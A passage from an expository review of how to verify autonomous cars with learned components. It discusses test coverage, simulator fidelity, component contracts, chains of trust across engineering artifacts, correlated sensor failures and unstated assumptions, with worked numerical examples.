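Sifakis and Harel also suggest grouping scenarios that should give the same result and testing one from each group. For example, all scenarios with three cars in a row at similar speeds might count as one case. This works for traffic rules but is risky for a camera network, because a change too small for a person to see can alter the output.

### Why neuron coverage is weak evidence

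Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. A line that no test runs is an obvious gap. Researchers have tried to apply the idea to neural networks by counting the neurons that at least one test activates. Bensalem and colleagues object that a neuron, unlike a line of code, has no clear meaning, and that coverage correlates only weakly with faults.

In the tiny network from the discussion of proofs, the inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 activate both neurons and produce an output of 0.4, so a single test gives full neuron coverage. If the requirement were that the output never exceeds 0.5, the network would pass this test and still be faulty, because its output reaches 0.6 when x₁ is 0.6.

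A measure based on scenarios would be closer to the requirement. Engineers could count the combinations of weather, light, speed and vehicle type from the operational design domain that they have tested. But Sifakis and Harel see no clear coverage criterion for autonomous systems, because nobody has a complete list of the requirements and possible scenarios. If nobody had listed a lorry parked across the road, the tests could cover the whole list and still miss it.

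### Whether the simulator can be trusted

Sifakis and Harel require three things of a simulator. It must look and behave realistically. It must keep an explicit record of the scene, such as each car's position and speed, so that a monitor can check whether the cars follow the rules. It must allow different levels of detail, since simulating route planning needs much less detail than simulating an emergency stop. They add that many industrial simulators run on game software, which produces convincing pictures but was not designed to keep such a record.

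Bensalem and colleagues point out that a simulated camera image can be photo-realistic without being real, and they ask for a rigorous argument that the difference does not matter. The network may rely on sensor noise or reflections whose absence from a rendered image no person would notice.

A simple bound shows how strong that argument has to be:

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of situations that pass in simulation but fail in reality

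If the second term could be as high as 1 per cent, no number of simulated runs can show that the failure rate is as low as one in a million. Showing that the term itself is that small, by comparing simulation with reality situation by situation, would take about three million real situations without a disagreement of this kind. That would require much of the road testing that simulation was meant to avoid.

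Engineers can check the simulator in pieces. They can compare simulated and real stopping distances on a wet track, and the network's errors on real photographs with its errors on rendered images of the same scenes. This requires far less driving, but it assumes that a simulator with accurate parts is accurate as a whole. Anyone who relies on simulation because they reject inferences from the parts to the whole system then has to make the same kind of inference about the simulator.

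### What advocates of contracts reply

Advocates of modular verification object that a whole-system test record applies only to the exact system tested. If the braking car gets a retrained camera network, the earlier runs were tests of a different system. Waymo faced this problem in July 2026, when it began driving a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with the sixth generation of its driving system. It put a specialist on board while it validated the combination, and did not rely on the miles its earlier vehicles had driven. With contracts, engineers could at least identify which guarantees the new body, brakes and sensor positions affect.

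A passed test also does not show which assumption made it pass. In clear air behind a wide vehicle, the radar and laser keep the median accurate whatever the camera reports. A braking car whose camera returned random numbers would pass every such test, with the same record as a car with an excellent camera. The fault would appear only when the radar or laser failed. Checking the camera against its own contract would expose the fault at once. Vin and colleagues found that splitting the argument also gave a tighter bound than whole-system testing in the same time.

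Whole-system testers can avoid this problem by recording every sensor's readings and comparing each with the true distance. But to decide whether the camera's errors are acceptable, they need a limit for the camera alone, which is a contract.

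## The view that every engineering artifact should be linked in a chain of trust

An engineer who proves the braking car's controller safe relies on a colleague's test report for the camera's error bound, and that colleague relied on other people's labels for the true distances. Advocates of a chain of trust want evidence about these handovers as well as the parts. Zheng and colleagues consider the central research problem to be building such a chain from what people and regulators intend, through perception and formal analysis, to what the machine physically does.

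### The argument for the chain

1. Every piece of safety evidence concerns a particular artifact. A proof covers one version of the controller's code, and a test log covers one set of weights.
2. Engineers derive each artifact from others. They write the labelling guide from the requirement, train the weights on the labels and generate the monitor from a formula.
3. A mistake in one derivation can make the evidence about every later artifact irrelevant, even if that evidence is correct.
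4. Anyone who claims that the car is safe therefore needs evidence about the derivations too.

The third premise is the most open to question because some mistakes do no harm, as when the median masks a bad camera reading in clear air. But engineers have to look for mistakes before they can tell which ones are harmless.

The black-box certification that Durand and colleagues propose would avoid most of the chain, but the testers would still have to turn the requirement into a pass mark, choose images that match the operational design domain, and make sure the weights in the car are the ones they tested.

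Under this view, a chain of trust needs more than traceability. A traceability record shows that a labelling guide came from a certain requirement, but the chain also needs a check that the guide covers what the requirement covers.

### Chains of trust in computer security

The phrase "chain of trust" comes from computer security. When a browser opens a bank's website, it receives a certificate containing the site's public key. An intermediate authority has signed that certificate, and a root authority has signed the intermediate's own certificate. The browser already holds the root's key, so it can check the signatures one after another.

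In an engineering chain, as in a cryptographic one, a broken link undermines everything that depends on it, and people have to accept the starting point without proof, whether it is a safety requirement or a root key.

Engineering chains of trust only partly resemble the certificate chains that browsers check. A signature proves who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true. A supplier can correctly sign a set of wrong labels. A browser runs the same test on every certificate and always gets a yes or no. In engineering, checking a formula against a requirement is a different task from checking labels against a guide, and the answer for a learned component may only be a probability. Engineering chains also branch. The camera's test result depends on the weights, the test images and the scoring software, and an error in any of them can invalidate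 it.

### Contracts, interfaces and transformations

Zheng and colleagues divide the checks into three obligations.

The contract obligation is to show that each component's assumptions hold, which engineers call discharging the assumptions. Suppose the controller's proof assumes that every distance reading arrives within 200 milliseconds. A test report showing an average delay of 170 milliseconds does not discharge this assumption, because individual readings may still take more than 200 milliseconds.

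The interface obligation is to ensure that information keeps its meaning when it passes between components. Besides using matching data types, the two sides have to agree on units, coordinates, timing, and how to express uncertainty or an unknown object. If the camera sits 1.8 metres behind the front bumper and measures from its lens, a reading of 40 metres means a gap of 38.2 metres. A controller that expects distances from the bumper will brake too late, even though the camera measured correctly and the controller followed its specification. This 1.8-metre error uses up nearly all of the two metres allowed for sensor error in the earlier stopping calculation.

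The transformation obligation is to show that each conversion preserves whatever later steps rely on. Suppose a detector gives a shape ahead a 40 per cent probability of being a pedestrian, and the software that builds the object list drops everything below 50 per cent. The planner then receives a list that omits the possible pedestrian and gives no indication of the detector's uncertainty.

For a planner that works from a list of objects, engineers can write the obligation as a formula. Suppose they have proved that the car stays at least *m* metres from every object on the list. They also need to show that

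for every real pedestrian *h*, the list contains an object *o* with distance(*o*, *h*) ≤ *e*

The car then stays at least *m* − *e* metres from every pedestrian. If *m* is 2 metres and *e* is half a metre, that minimum is 1.5 metres. If the list omits someone, the theorem about listed objects is still true, but it doesn't protect that person. Zheng and colleagues describe the same case, in which a pedestrian is missing from the scene description and the reasoning is formally correct about a world that doesn't match the real one.

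Transformations also occur during development, when engineers turn a requirement into a formula or compile a proved property into a monitor. They can either prove the translator correct once for all inputs or compare each output with its source. Comparing each output suits translations by an AI model, because then nobody has to trust the model.

Zheng and colleagues propose sending each value across an interface with its uncertainty, its origin, the conditions in which it is valid and the conversions it has been through.

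### A chain in which every artifact passes

Suppose the braking car must also stop for pedestrians, and the regulator counts wheelchair users as pedestrians. The table lists invented artifacts, each of which passes its own check.

| Artifact | Content | Its own check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The car must not hit a pedestrian | Review against the regulation | Clear and correct |
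| Labelling guide | "Mark every person standing, walking or running" | Two people label the same images | 98% agreement |
| Labels | Wheelchair users left as background | A second team compares a sample with the guide | 99.5% correct |
| Network | Detects pedestrians | Test on unseen labelled images | Finds 99.9% |
| Planner | Brakes for every reported pedestrian | Proof that assumes all pedestrians are reported | Proof accepted |

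The car is unsafe for wheelchair users, and better training would not help. The labels treat wheelchair users as background, so training penalises the network for detecting them. The test on unseen images uses the same labels, which means a correct detection would count as a false alarm.

An average detection rate also hides the fault. If one pedestrian in 200 uses a wheelchair, and the network misses every wheelchair user but detects 99.9 per cent of other pedestrians, it still detects 0.995 × 0.999, or 99.4 per cent, of all pedestrians. It would meet a 99 per cent requirement even if the test labels were right.

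The check that catches the fault is the one between the requirement and the labelling guide. Let *R* be the kinds of people whom the requirement counts as pedestrians and *L* the kinds whom the guide tells people to mark. The link is sound only if

*R* ⊆ *L*

Wheelchair users belong to *R* but not to *L*. A reviewer with the two documents could find this in an afternoon, without inspecting any images or model weights.

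A careful contract check reveals the same fault. The planner assumes that the network reports all pedestrians, but the test supports only the claim that it reports 99.9 per cent of *labelled* pedestrians. The test result would meet the assumption only if "all" were replaced by a probability and the labels included every pedestrian, which they do not. An interface check that compared only names would miss the fault, because both components use the word "pedestrian".

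Other safeguards might still prevent the collision, such as a laser override like the one Bansal and colleagues tested, which brakes for obstacles without classifying them. A whole-system test would expose the fault if the scenarios included a wheelchair user, but a tester working from the labelling guide would probably leave them out too. The link check also depends on someone having thought to include wheelchair users in *R*.

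### Three attempts to build the links

Several research groups have built tools that connect engineering artifacts in this way.

| | ALC toolchain | FOCETA | DesCert with RACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts linked | Architecture, experiments, training data, networks, test results, safety case | Requirements, formulas, monitors, simulation runs, assurance case | Requirements, tests, architecture, code contracts, analysis results |
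| Main demonstrations | Simulated underwater vehicle, tenth-scale car | Speed-limit control, valet parking, anaesthetic pump | Fail-safe software for a drone |
| Learned components | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main checks | Origin and version of every file | Analysis of requirements, monitoring of runs | Model checking, generated tests, analysis of code |

#### ALC: following a network back to its data

*Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) presents the ALC toolchain, developed at Vanderbilt University. The toolchain keeps a model of the system's architecture, written partly in the modelling language SysML, together with the experiments, datasets, trained networks and safety case. It stores each experiment's settings with its results so that others can repeat the experiment. According to Vanderbilt University, the record for each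 network lists every data file used in training. If training continued from an earlier network, the record includes that network's record, so a reviewer can trace any network back to the original data.

The main demonstration was a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed. A conventional planner with access to the pipeline's true position generated the training data, and a network learned to choose the heading from camera images. The safety case had about 100 blocks, and a reviewer could go directly from a claim about the network to the component in the architecture model and the test data.

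Such links help a reviewer find gaps in the evidence. The training runs varied the pipeline's layout but always used a flat seabed, clear water, and a pipe of the same size and colour. A reviewer who follows the links can see that the training data do not cover murky water, but the toolchain does not detect this gap itself. In the wheelchair example, it would lead a reviewer to the labelled images, but the reviewer would have to notice who was missing from them.

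Hartsell and colleagues also acknowledge that their formal verification, which estimates a network's possible outputs, is typically not enough to assure a complete system. Their second demonstration used a tenth-scale car with a learned controller and a conventional backup. They had not yet worked out how to combine evidence about the individual components into a prediction for the whole car.

#### FOCETA: from a sentence to a monitor

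FOCETA, a European research project, focused on the links that begin with requirements. Engineers write each requirement by filling in a sentence template with terms from an ontology, a list of defined concepts and the relations between them. Software checks for missing, conflicting or redundant requirements and helps turn each sentence into a temporal-logic formula. Another tool uses the formula to generate a monitor that checks simulated runs.

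In the speed-limit study, one formula required the car never to exceed the current limit. The monitor reported a violation whenever a new sign lowered the limit, because no car can slow down instantly. A second formula allowed a set time to slow down and a small margin. Checking the first formula against actual behaviour exposed a difference between what the engineers wrote and what they presumably meant.

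The valet-parking study linked requirements for different components. The top-level goal was for the car not to cause a collision. The engineers used the controller's greatest deviation from its path and the longest braking distance to derive a safety distance. The emergency brake had to stop the car for any obstacle within that distance, and the learned detector had to recognise every such obstacle. These two requirements form a contract link, because the brake's guarantee is useful only if the detector meets its own guarantee.

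Simulation then revealed a problem that the requirements did not cover. In a scenario with two pedestrians, the car hit the second one only when that pedestrian was a child, not an adult or an elderly person. The project's method is to feed such findings back into the requirements and repeat the checks. In the reported trial, however, the safety shield received the true positions of obstacles, so the trial did not test the link between the learned detector and the shield.

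#### DesCert and RACK: from requirements to code

DesCert was part of ARCOS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA to speed up software certification. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes its use on conventional software that takes over when a drone has a low battery, loses its satellite signal or ground contact, or leaves its permitted area. The team wrote the requirements in a structured language called CLEAR. A tool used these requirements to generate tests and a model for Sally, a program that searches for ways to violate a property. Other tools checked the timing of messages between components and analysed some of the code.

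Writing the requirements precisely exposed an unverified assumption. In the original plan, a drone with a low battery would either return to the launch site or land at once. The engineers realised that returning requires a working satellite signal, so they added a third response for when the battery is low and there is no signal.

DesCert also uses "ontic types", labels for what a number represents in the world. Ground speed and air speed may both be decimal numbers in metres per second, but a checker can reject code that uses one in place of the other. This is an automatic check of the interface obligation, although in 2022 the labels did not yet extend from the requirements to the source code. An ontic type cannot show that a calculation is right. The report prints the distance between two points as

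(x₁² − x₂²) + (y₁² − y₂²) + (z₁² − z₂²)

which would put the points (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0) at a distance of zero. The true distance is about 4.2. This may be a slip only in the report, but a type checker would accept it because the inputs are positions.

In another example, a proof covers less than the claim it supports. The property, as stated in words, requires the software to leave its normal state whenever the battery falls below a threshold. The formula that Sally checked fixes the battery level at 19, so it covers only that reading, not every reading below the threshold. Shankar and colleagues also note that nobody had yet certified the translation from CLEAR to Sally. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the model may not apply to the requirements.

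RACK, which GE Aerospace and Galois developed, stores evidence from many tools in a single graph, according to Vanderbilt University's *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. For example, the graph links a test to the requirement it verifies and to its result. An engineer can search the graph for every requirement that has no test or whose test failed. In its standard mode, RACK rejects a link to an item that does not exist. It has loaded and checked 2.5 million facts in under 15 minutes.

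Later work joined these tools together. Rushby had complained in *Evidential Tool Bus* that engineers typically combine several tools and custom code into a one-off process that outsiders can hardly repeat, although an aircraft maker may need to revisit the design 50 years later. The Evidential Tool Bus runs such tools in a recorded workflow, and FOCETA used it to maintain assurance cases. *Continuous safety & security evidence generation, curation and assurance case construction* (Shankar, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer version to connect DesCert, RACK and assurance-case tools in an industrial aviation workflow. DesCert has also moved from the small drone to an industrial-scale defence avionics platform, according to SoS-VO's *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs*.

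Engineers did not report comparing a labelling guide with a requirement in any of the three main demonstrations. ALC came closest on the data side because it preserves the path to the training data, and FOCETA came closest on the requirements side because its ontology defines each term once. An ontology that also applied to the labels could catch the wheelchair error automatically if its definition of a pedestrian was right.

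### What the chain costs

A car has thousands of artifacts, and checking every link by hand would take an enormous amount of work. *Towards digital engineering* (Huang, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2020) lists cost, the protection of trade secrets and a shortage of trained engineers among the obstacles to keeping complete digital records of products. Shankar and colleagues did not seriously attempt to qualify their checking tools under aviation rules because they expected it to be extremely costly.

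They propose spreading the work of qualifying a tool over many uses. If qualification takes 2,000 hours and each use saves two hours of manual checking, the time is recovered after 1,000 uses. Wide use also gives people more chances to find the tool's faults, because a failure on any project is evidence against it.

Conventional certification is also often slow, costly and inconsistent because it relies so heavily on human evaluators, according to Vanderbilt University's *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*. Traub, in *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production*, says that users of ArcCert, a Lockheed Martin tool suite that collects evidence throughout development, need less time and effort to prepare for certification. These preliminary results come from the company's own pilot projects, which concerned conventional software standards. They are encouraging for requirements, code and tests,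 but provide little evidence about the cost of checking datasets and labels.

Engineers can also save money by choosing which links to check most carefully. A link deserves priority if an error there could kill someone and no later check would reveal it. The labelling guide meets both conditions and is cheap to check, whereas anyone who tries to read a log will probably notice a mistake in its file format immediately.

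### When complete-looking links mislead

A graph with no missing links may persuade reviewers that the system is safe. In the wheelchair example, a search for requirements without a passing test would find nothing.

Shankar and colleagues illustrate the danger with a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel leaked during in-flight refuelling and ignited on contact with a very hot duct. The aircraft's safety case had been prepared only a few years earlier, and the official investigation concluded that a properly conducted one would have prevented the loss. Shankar and colleagues believe the case drew attention away from the simple requirement to keep fuel away from sources of ignition.

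Long chains make this worse because errors accumulate. If one link in 100 is wrong and errors are independent, a chain of 200 links has about a 13 per cent chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing no error. Huang and colleagues point out that attackers, faulty equipment, software and human mistakes can all corrupt such records, and that it is extremely difficult to ensure that a long chain is sound.

One remedy is to record a link separately from any check of it. An entry might show that the guide came from requirement 12, and that a named reviewer compared the two lists of road users on a certain date and found that wheelchair users were missing. If nobody has made the comparison, the entry should be marked "unchecked", and a search for gaps should find it.

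Shankar and colleagues would also change the design itself to allow "efficient" arguments, in which a sceptical reviewer can easily find any flaw. Keeping hot ducts away from fuel tanks allows such an argument, because anyone inspecting the aircraft can see whether the rule holds. A long argument that a particular duct will never become hot enough to ignite the fuel, or that its insulation will never fray, is much harder to check. This is another reason to keep the camera out of the braking car's monitor.

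### Links that no formal check can cover

A proof cannot show that a scene description matches the street, because the street is not a mathematical object. Zheng and colleagues accept that engineers will have to test such links. They want each claim to keep its own kind of evidence and its own assumptions, and they reject merging proofs, test results and field reports into one confidence score.

The weak links limit the conclusion. If the planner's proof is perfect but the only evidence that the scene description is right is 299 tests without a failure, the engineers can claim 99 per cent reliability for that step at 95 per cent confidence, and the proof cannot raise that figure. A chain of trust for a learned component therefore cannot offer the certainty of a browser's signature check.

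People also have to validate the requirement. Software can compare *R* with *L* once someone has written both down, but it cannot prove that *R* includes everyone who matters. Engineers can make omissions less likely by consulting wheelchair users, studying accident reports, and testing with people whom the requirements do not mention separately. FOCETA's simulations varied the pedestrian's age, which is how the engineers learned that the only pedestrians the car hit were children.

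## Whether guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole

The rules for combining contracts are theorems, so guarantees about the parts add up to a guarantee about the whole when all the contracts refer to the same scenario distribution and every assumption holds. Researchers disagree about how often real systems meet those conditions. Vin and colleagues think engineers can meet them for a braking car, while Sifakis and Harel doubt that anyone can for a car in traffic. Correct results about the parts can fail to protect the whole car for four reasons. The controller may change what the camera sees, several parts may fail from the same cause, engineers may leave an assumption unstated or unchecked, or the modules may have no interface for which anyone could write a contract.

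### The controller changes what the camera sees

Suppose the camera's distance error exceeds its limit in 0.1 per cent of images when the vehicle ahead is more than 20 metres away, and in 5 per cent when it is closer. Engineers test the camera on recordings of human drivers, who spend 2 per cent of their time within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead. The error rate is

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

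The car's controller brakes later than people do and spends 20 per cent of its time within 20 metres. With the same weights, the camera's error rate is now

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% ≈ 1.1%

The test result was correct for the mix of distances tested, but the controller has since changed that mix. Errors can also build up. If the camera overestimates the distance, the car gets closer, where the camera is less accurate.

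Researchers call a test on recordings "open-loop" because the model's outputs do not affect its next input. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that an open-loop test scores a driving model in situations an expert driver reached, while a closed-loop test scores it in situations the model itself brought about. To narrow this gap, the open-loop benchmark NAVSIM now includes images rendered near the human driver's path, but *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the model still never sees a view that its own plan produced. Open-loop tests also cannot measure whether a model recovers from its mistakes, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

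Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving models. Across seven models, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path predicted closed-loop performance poorly. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would be perfect prediction, but the correlation calculated from the seven pairs of numbers they print is only −0.14. NAVSIM's overall score, which penalises collisions and rewards progress, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. The correlation for its collision component alone was only 0.45.

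The low figure for collisions is weaker evidence against component tests than it seems, because the closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. The model with the best collision score came fifth in the closed-loop test, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. The eight models also differ in sensors, network design and training data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within a single family of models.

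Advocates of contracts can answer the feedback objection with the state-dependent perception contracts described earlier. A contract that gives 0.1 per cent beyond 20 metres and 5 per cent within 20 metres stays true however late the controller brakes, and the closed-loop calculation supplies the time spent at each distance. But the state has to include everything the controller changes that affects the camera image. For example, hard braking tips the car's nose down, which alters the image even at the same distance and speed.

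### Failures that share a cause

Suppose two sensors each miss a vehicle once in 1,000 situations. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in a million situations. Now suppose that one in 10,000 situations disables both sensors, while each sensor's total failure rate is still one in 1,000. They now fail together about once in 10,000 situations, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Testing each sensor separately cannot reveal the difference because neither sensor's own failure rate has changed. Even 3,000 tests of the pair would have only a 26 per cent chance of including the shared cause.

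Fog is one shared cause of sensor errors, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also points to software and calibration. Software can freeze or delay data before the car combines the readings, and a calibration fault can shift measured positions while every sensor appears to work. If a clock fault delays the braking car's radar and laser readings by 0.2 seconds while it closes on a vehicle at 20 metres per second, both distance readings are 4 metres too long. The median of the radar, laser and camera readings is then also 4 metres too long, even if the camera is right.

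Independence matters most when engineers use one sensor as a backup for another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for separate sensing channels, such as one with cameras and another with radar and laser sensors, each good enough for the car to drive safely using it alone. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, so engineers can test each channel to a much lower standard than the pair must meet.

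Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculate how much of this benefit remains when failures are correlated:

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

Here *p* is the failure probability of each network, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. In the example above, a correlation of just 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from one in a million to one in 10,000.

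They then measured the correlation for pairs of image classifiers. On handwritten letters, it was 0.71 for two networks with the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights. When all three differed, it was still 0.58. On small colour photographs, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65. Using separate training data accounted for nearly all the improvement, and changing the architecture made almost no difference. If two networks each fail once in 1,000 cases and the correlation is 0.6, combining them reduces the failure rate only to six in 10,000.

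When trained on different data from one another, these classifiers misclassified about 10 per cent of letters and 34 per cent of photographs, so the results may not apply to rare failures. Giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation further, and a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit. But engineers would have to demonstrate the low correlation, and by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula they would need roughly three million paired observations to support a joint failure rate of one in a million. Testing the pair directly takes about as many, so redundancy no longer saves any testing.

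Vin and colleagues' rule for combining contracts does not assume that failures are independent, but it applies only when every part has to work. If two sensors back each other up and nobody knows how their failures overlap, the only guarantee is that both fail in at most one situation in 1,000, the same as for one sensor. The second sensor may make the car much safer, but it does not strengthen the guarantee. To show a stronger guarantee, engineers have to identify the shared causes of failure, such as the clock, the power supply or fog, and bound the probability of each, which they can do only for causes that somebody has thought of.

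### Assumptions that nobody stated

Assumptions can go missing even in a system with no learned parts. *Trust by design* (Fettke and Reisig, 2026) considers a retailer's refund department and claims that every refund request is eventually accepted or rejected. It derives this from one property of each of the department's six modules. The module that assigns staff makes progress only if a suitable employee is free, but the final theorem omits this condition. Employees are also forbidden to decide their own refund requests. If the only employee authorised to handle an item asks for a refund on it, the request waits forever, even though every module works as specified.

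The braking car could have a similar gap. The car-following proof described earlier covers cars that start 79 to 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead. If the camera first detects that vehicle at 60 metres, the controller takes over in a state the proof does not cover. The proof is correct and the camera may meet its contract, but together they do not show that the car is safe.

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) examined 104 papers on cyber-physical systems published between 2014 and 2024 (43 on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance) to see which assumptions researchers write down. They marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it, and any statement of what would happen if an assumption failed. They then labelled the assumptions by subject and grouped the labels into four categories.

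This gave 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption could have several labels, and the table shows how the 637 labels were distributed.

| Category | Share of labels | Typical assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The equations describe the vehicle accurately |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other road users behave within stated limits |
| Physical | 18.7% | The system starts in a certain set of states |
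| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise stays below a bound |

Safety was the most common type of guarantee, with 27 per cent of the guarantee labels. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Assumptions about neural networks were rare for every type of guarantee. Many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states, as in the car-following example.

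These shares do not show how many guarantees are wrong. Some of the systems may not use cameras at all, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their broadest modelling label may include assumptions about perception. They also studied research papers rather than the documents carmakers keep, and page limits may explain some of the omissions. The findings still matter for modular verification, because engineers cannot check a camera's guarantee against a controller's assumptions about the camera if nobody has written those assumptions down.

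One of the surveyed papers states such a need precisely, proving safety only when at most *k* of any *m* consecutive measurements are missing. Li and colleagues recommend stating similar limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and showing how the guarantee changes as sensing gets worse. For random errors, they also recommend reporting the risk that the collected data are misleading separately from the risk that a particular run fails.

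### Measuring whether an assumption still holds

An assumption about a camera's errors may hold in one city and fail in another. Peper and colleagues propose to measure this and make the result part of the guarantee. Their model of the camera, as described earlier, gives a range of probabilities for each estimate, and a model checker works out the worst case for the whole system. The engineers then validate the model in the new environment:

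1. They collect the camera's estimates there and group them by true state.
2. For each state, they use Bayes' rule to work out how plausible different error probabilities are, given the new data.
3. They draw many sets of error probabilities according to that plausibility and count the share that falls within the model's ranges. This share is the confidence for that state.
4. They take the median confidence across all states.

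The resulting guarantee combines a minimum success rate with a level of confidence in it. For example, an engineer might say with 70 per cent confidence that the system succeeds in at least 80 per cent of runs in the new environment.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker guaranteed a success probability between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on the starting point. In four sets of data from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. They then added a constant error to the estimates in ten other environments. The actual success rate fell to between 2.5 and 50.5 per cent, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

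This test was easy because the added errors were all at least 2.45 units, while the agent only had to get within 2 units of the target. The researchers left out environments with smaller errors because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model's ranges. A carmaker would probably need the most help with these borderline cases.

Using the median is also risky. If the camera behaves as expected in most states but not when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres, the median may stay high even though the assumption fails where braking matters most. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data can make the lowest confidence misleadingly small, but their formal guarantee applies only to the most conservative version of the method.

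The second test used a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill and estimates its position from images. The guaranteed success probability was 0.9991 from two starting states, both already near the goal and at almost full speed. Even this system, whose state consists only of position and speed, required a model with about 23,000 transitions. Peper and colleagues name scale as the method's most obvious limitation. The results also depend on how finely the engineers divide the states. In the first test, halving the width of the divisions raised the guaranteed success probability from 0.036 to 0.9998.

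### When the modules share no readable interface

All the contracts discussed so far concern quantities with a known meaning, such as a distance. Neural networks often exchange latent vectors instead, which are lists of numbers whose meaning emerges in training. An engineer can compare a distance reading of 40 metres with the true distance, but there is no true value for the 37th number in a latent vector. After retraining, that number may represent something different. An engineer could still write a contract for it, but could not check the contract against anything on the road.

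Hasuo and colleagues report that a working group at a 2023 meeting discussed two modular designs. In one, an encoder network produces a latent vector that several tasks share. In the other, networks in a pipeline pass latent vectors from one to the next. The group thought modular designs let teams divide the work and reuse parts, make gaps in training and test data easier to find, and might need less of that data. A failure in one module may also stay within that module.

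However, the group found that assume-guarantee reasoning, which is well understood for conventional components, is not yet established for learned ones. In the shared design, modules may sometimes operate independently, which makes it hard to define rules between them. In the pipeline, a latent vector may leak unwanted information, and it is hard to tell whether a decision based on it is correct. A system can therefore be modular for the teams that build it even if a verifier has nothing to write a contract about.

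End-to-end systems replace the modules with one network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that steered a vehicle using a camera and a laser range finder. Supporters argue that interfaces between modules discard useful information. For example, a conventional detector might report a box labelled "pedestrian" without recording that the person is looking at a phone.

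*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) says that end-to-end systems reduce this loss of information, the build-up of errors between modules, and conflicts between the modules' objectives. It also warns that they are harder to interpret, which raises concerns about debugging and verification, and reports that conventional modular systems still dominate in deployed vehicles. An engineer can write a contract for an end-to-end car, but it has to cover everything from the images to the brakes, so it is a claim about the whole system and does not combine guarantees about parts.

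### What it costs to restore an interface

Advocates of modular verification want designers to put readable interfaces back. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026) report in *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* that participants at a March 2026 meeting favoured symbolic world models, explicit scene descriptions of the kind Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues proposed. These descriptions let engineers trace faults to a module, check rules, and measure which kinds of scene their tests have covered. The participants conceded that guarantees about components often do not match the system properties that matter in practice. They also wanted better theories of interface contracts and of how uncertainty passes between modules.

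A less drastic change is to keep the end-to-end network and train it to produce auxiliary outputs, such as a list of objects, alongside the path. These outputs help with debugging but are weaker evidence of safety, because the path does not have to depend on them. The network could list a pedestrian and still plan a path through that person. A guarantee about the list protects the pedestrian only if the planner relies on the list or a separate check compares the path with it. Hasuo and colleagues' working group suggested causal interventions to test whether a network makes decisions for the right reasons. For example, an engineer could remove the pedestrian from the network's internal representation and see whether the path changes.

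Designers can also choose to assume nothing about the latent vector, as Corsi and colleagues did with their small control network. This gives a valid contract only where the network's other inputs, such as laser distances, are enough to keep the robot safe.

There is little evidence on how much these interfaces reduce performance. Kapse notes that no standard benchmark compares end-to-end and modular systems fairly. Wang and colleagues collected closed-loop scores for the eight models, ranging from 46 to 89 out of 100, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to their interfaces.

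Two results suggest that an explicit interface need not reduce performance much. One is DriveMA's benchmark record, mentioned earlier. The other comes from Zheng and colleagues, whose system for choosing safe drone landing sites uses a symbolic world model and outperformed purely neural methods, although they give no figures. Neither result comes from comparing the same network with and without the interface. The objection that explicit interfaces reduce performance rests on a plausible argument about lost information, not on a controlled measurement.

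### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A fair experiment would use guarantees about the parts to predict how the whole car performs, then test the prediction. It could work as follows:

1. One team builds many driving systems with the same sensors, training data and computing budget. Each system has a version in which the planner receives only an explicit list of objects and another in which it receives a latent vector.
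2. A second team writes contracts for the versions with object lists, tests their parts separately, and publishes a lower bound on each car's success rate before anyone tests the whole car.
3. A third team tests every car in a closed loop, first with the scenario distribution named in the contracts. It then adds conditions that the second team did not know about, such as new weather, a later-braking controller, or a clock fault that affects two sensors.

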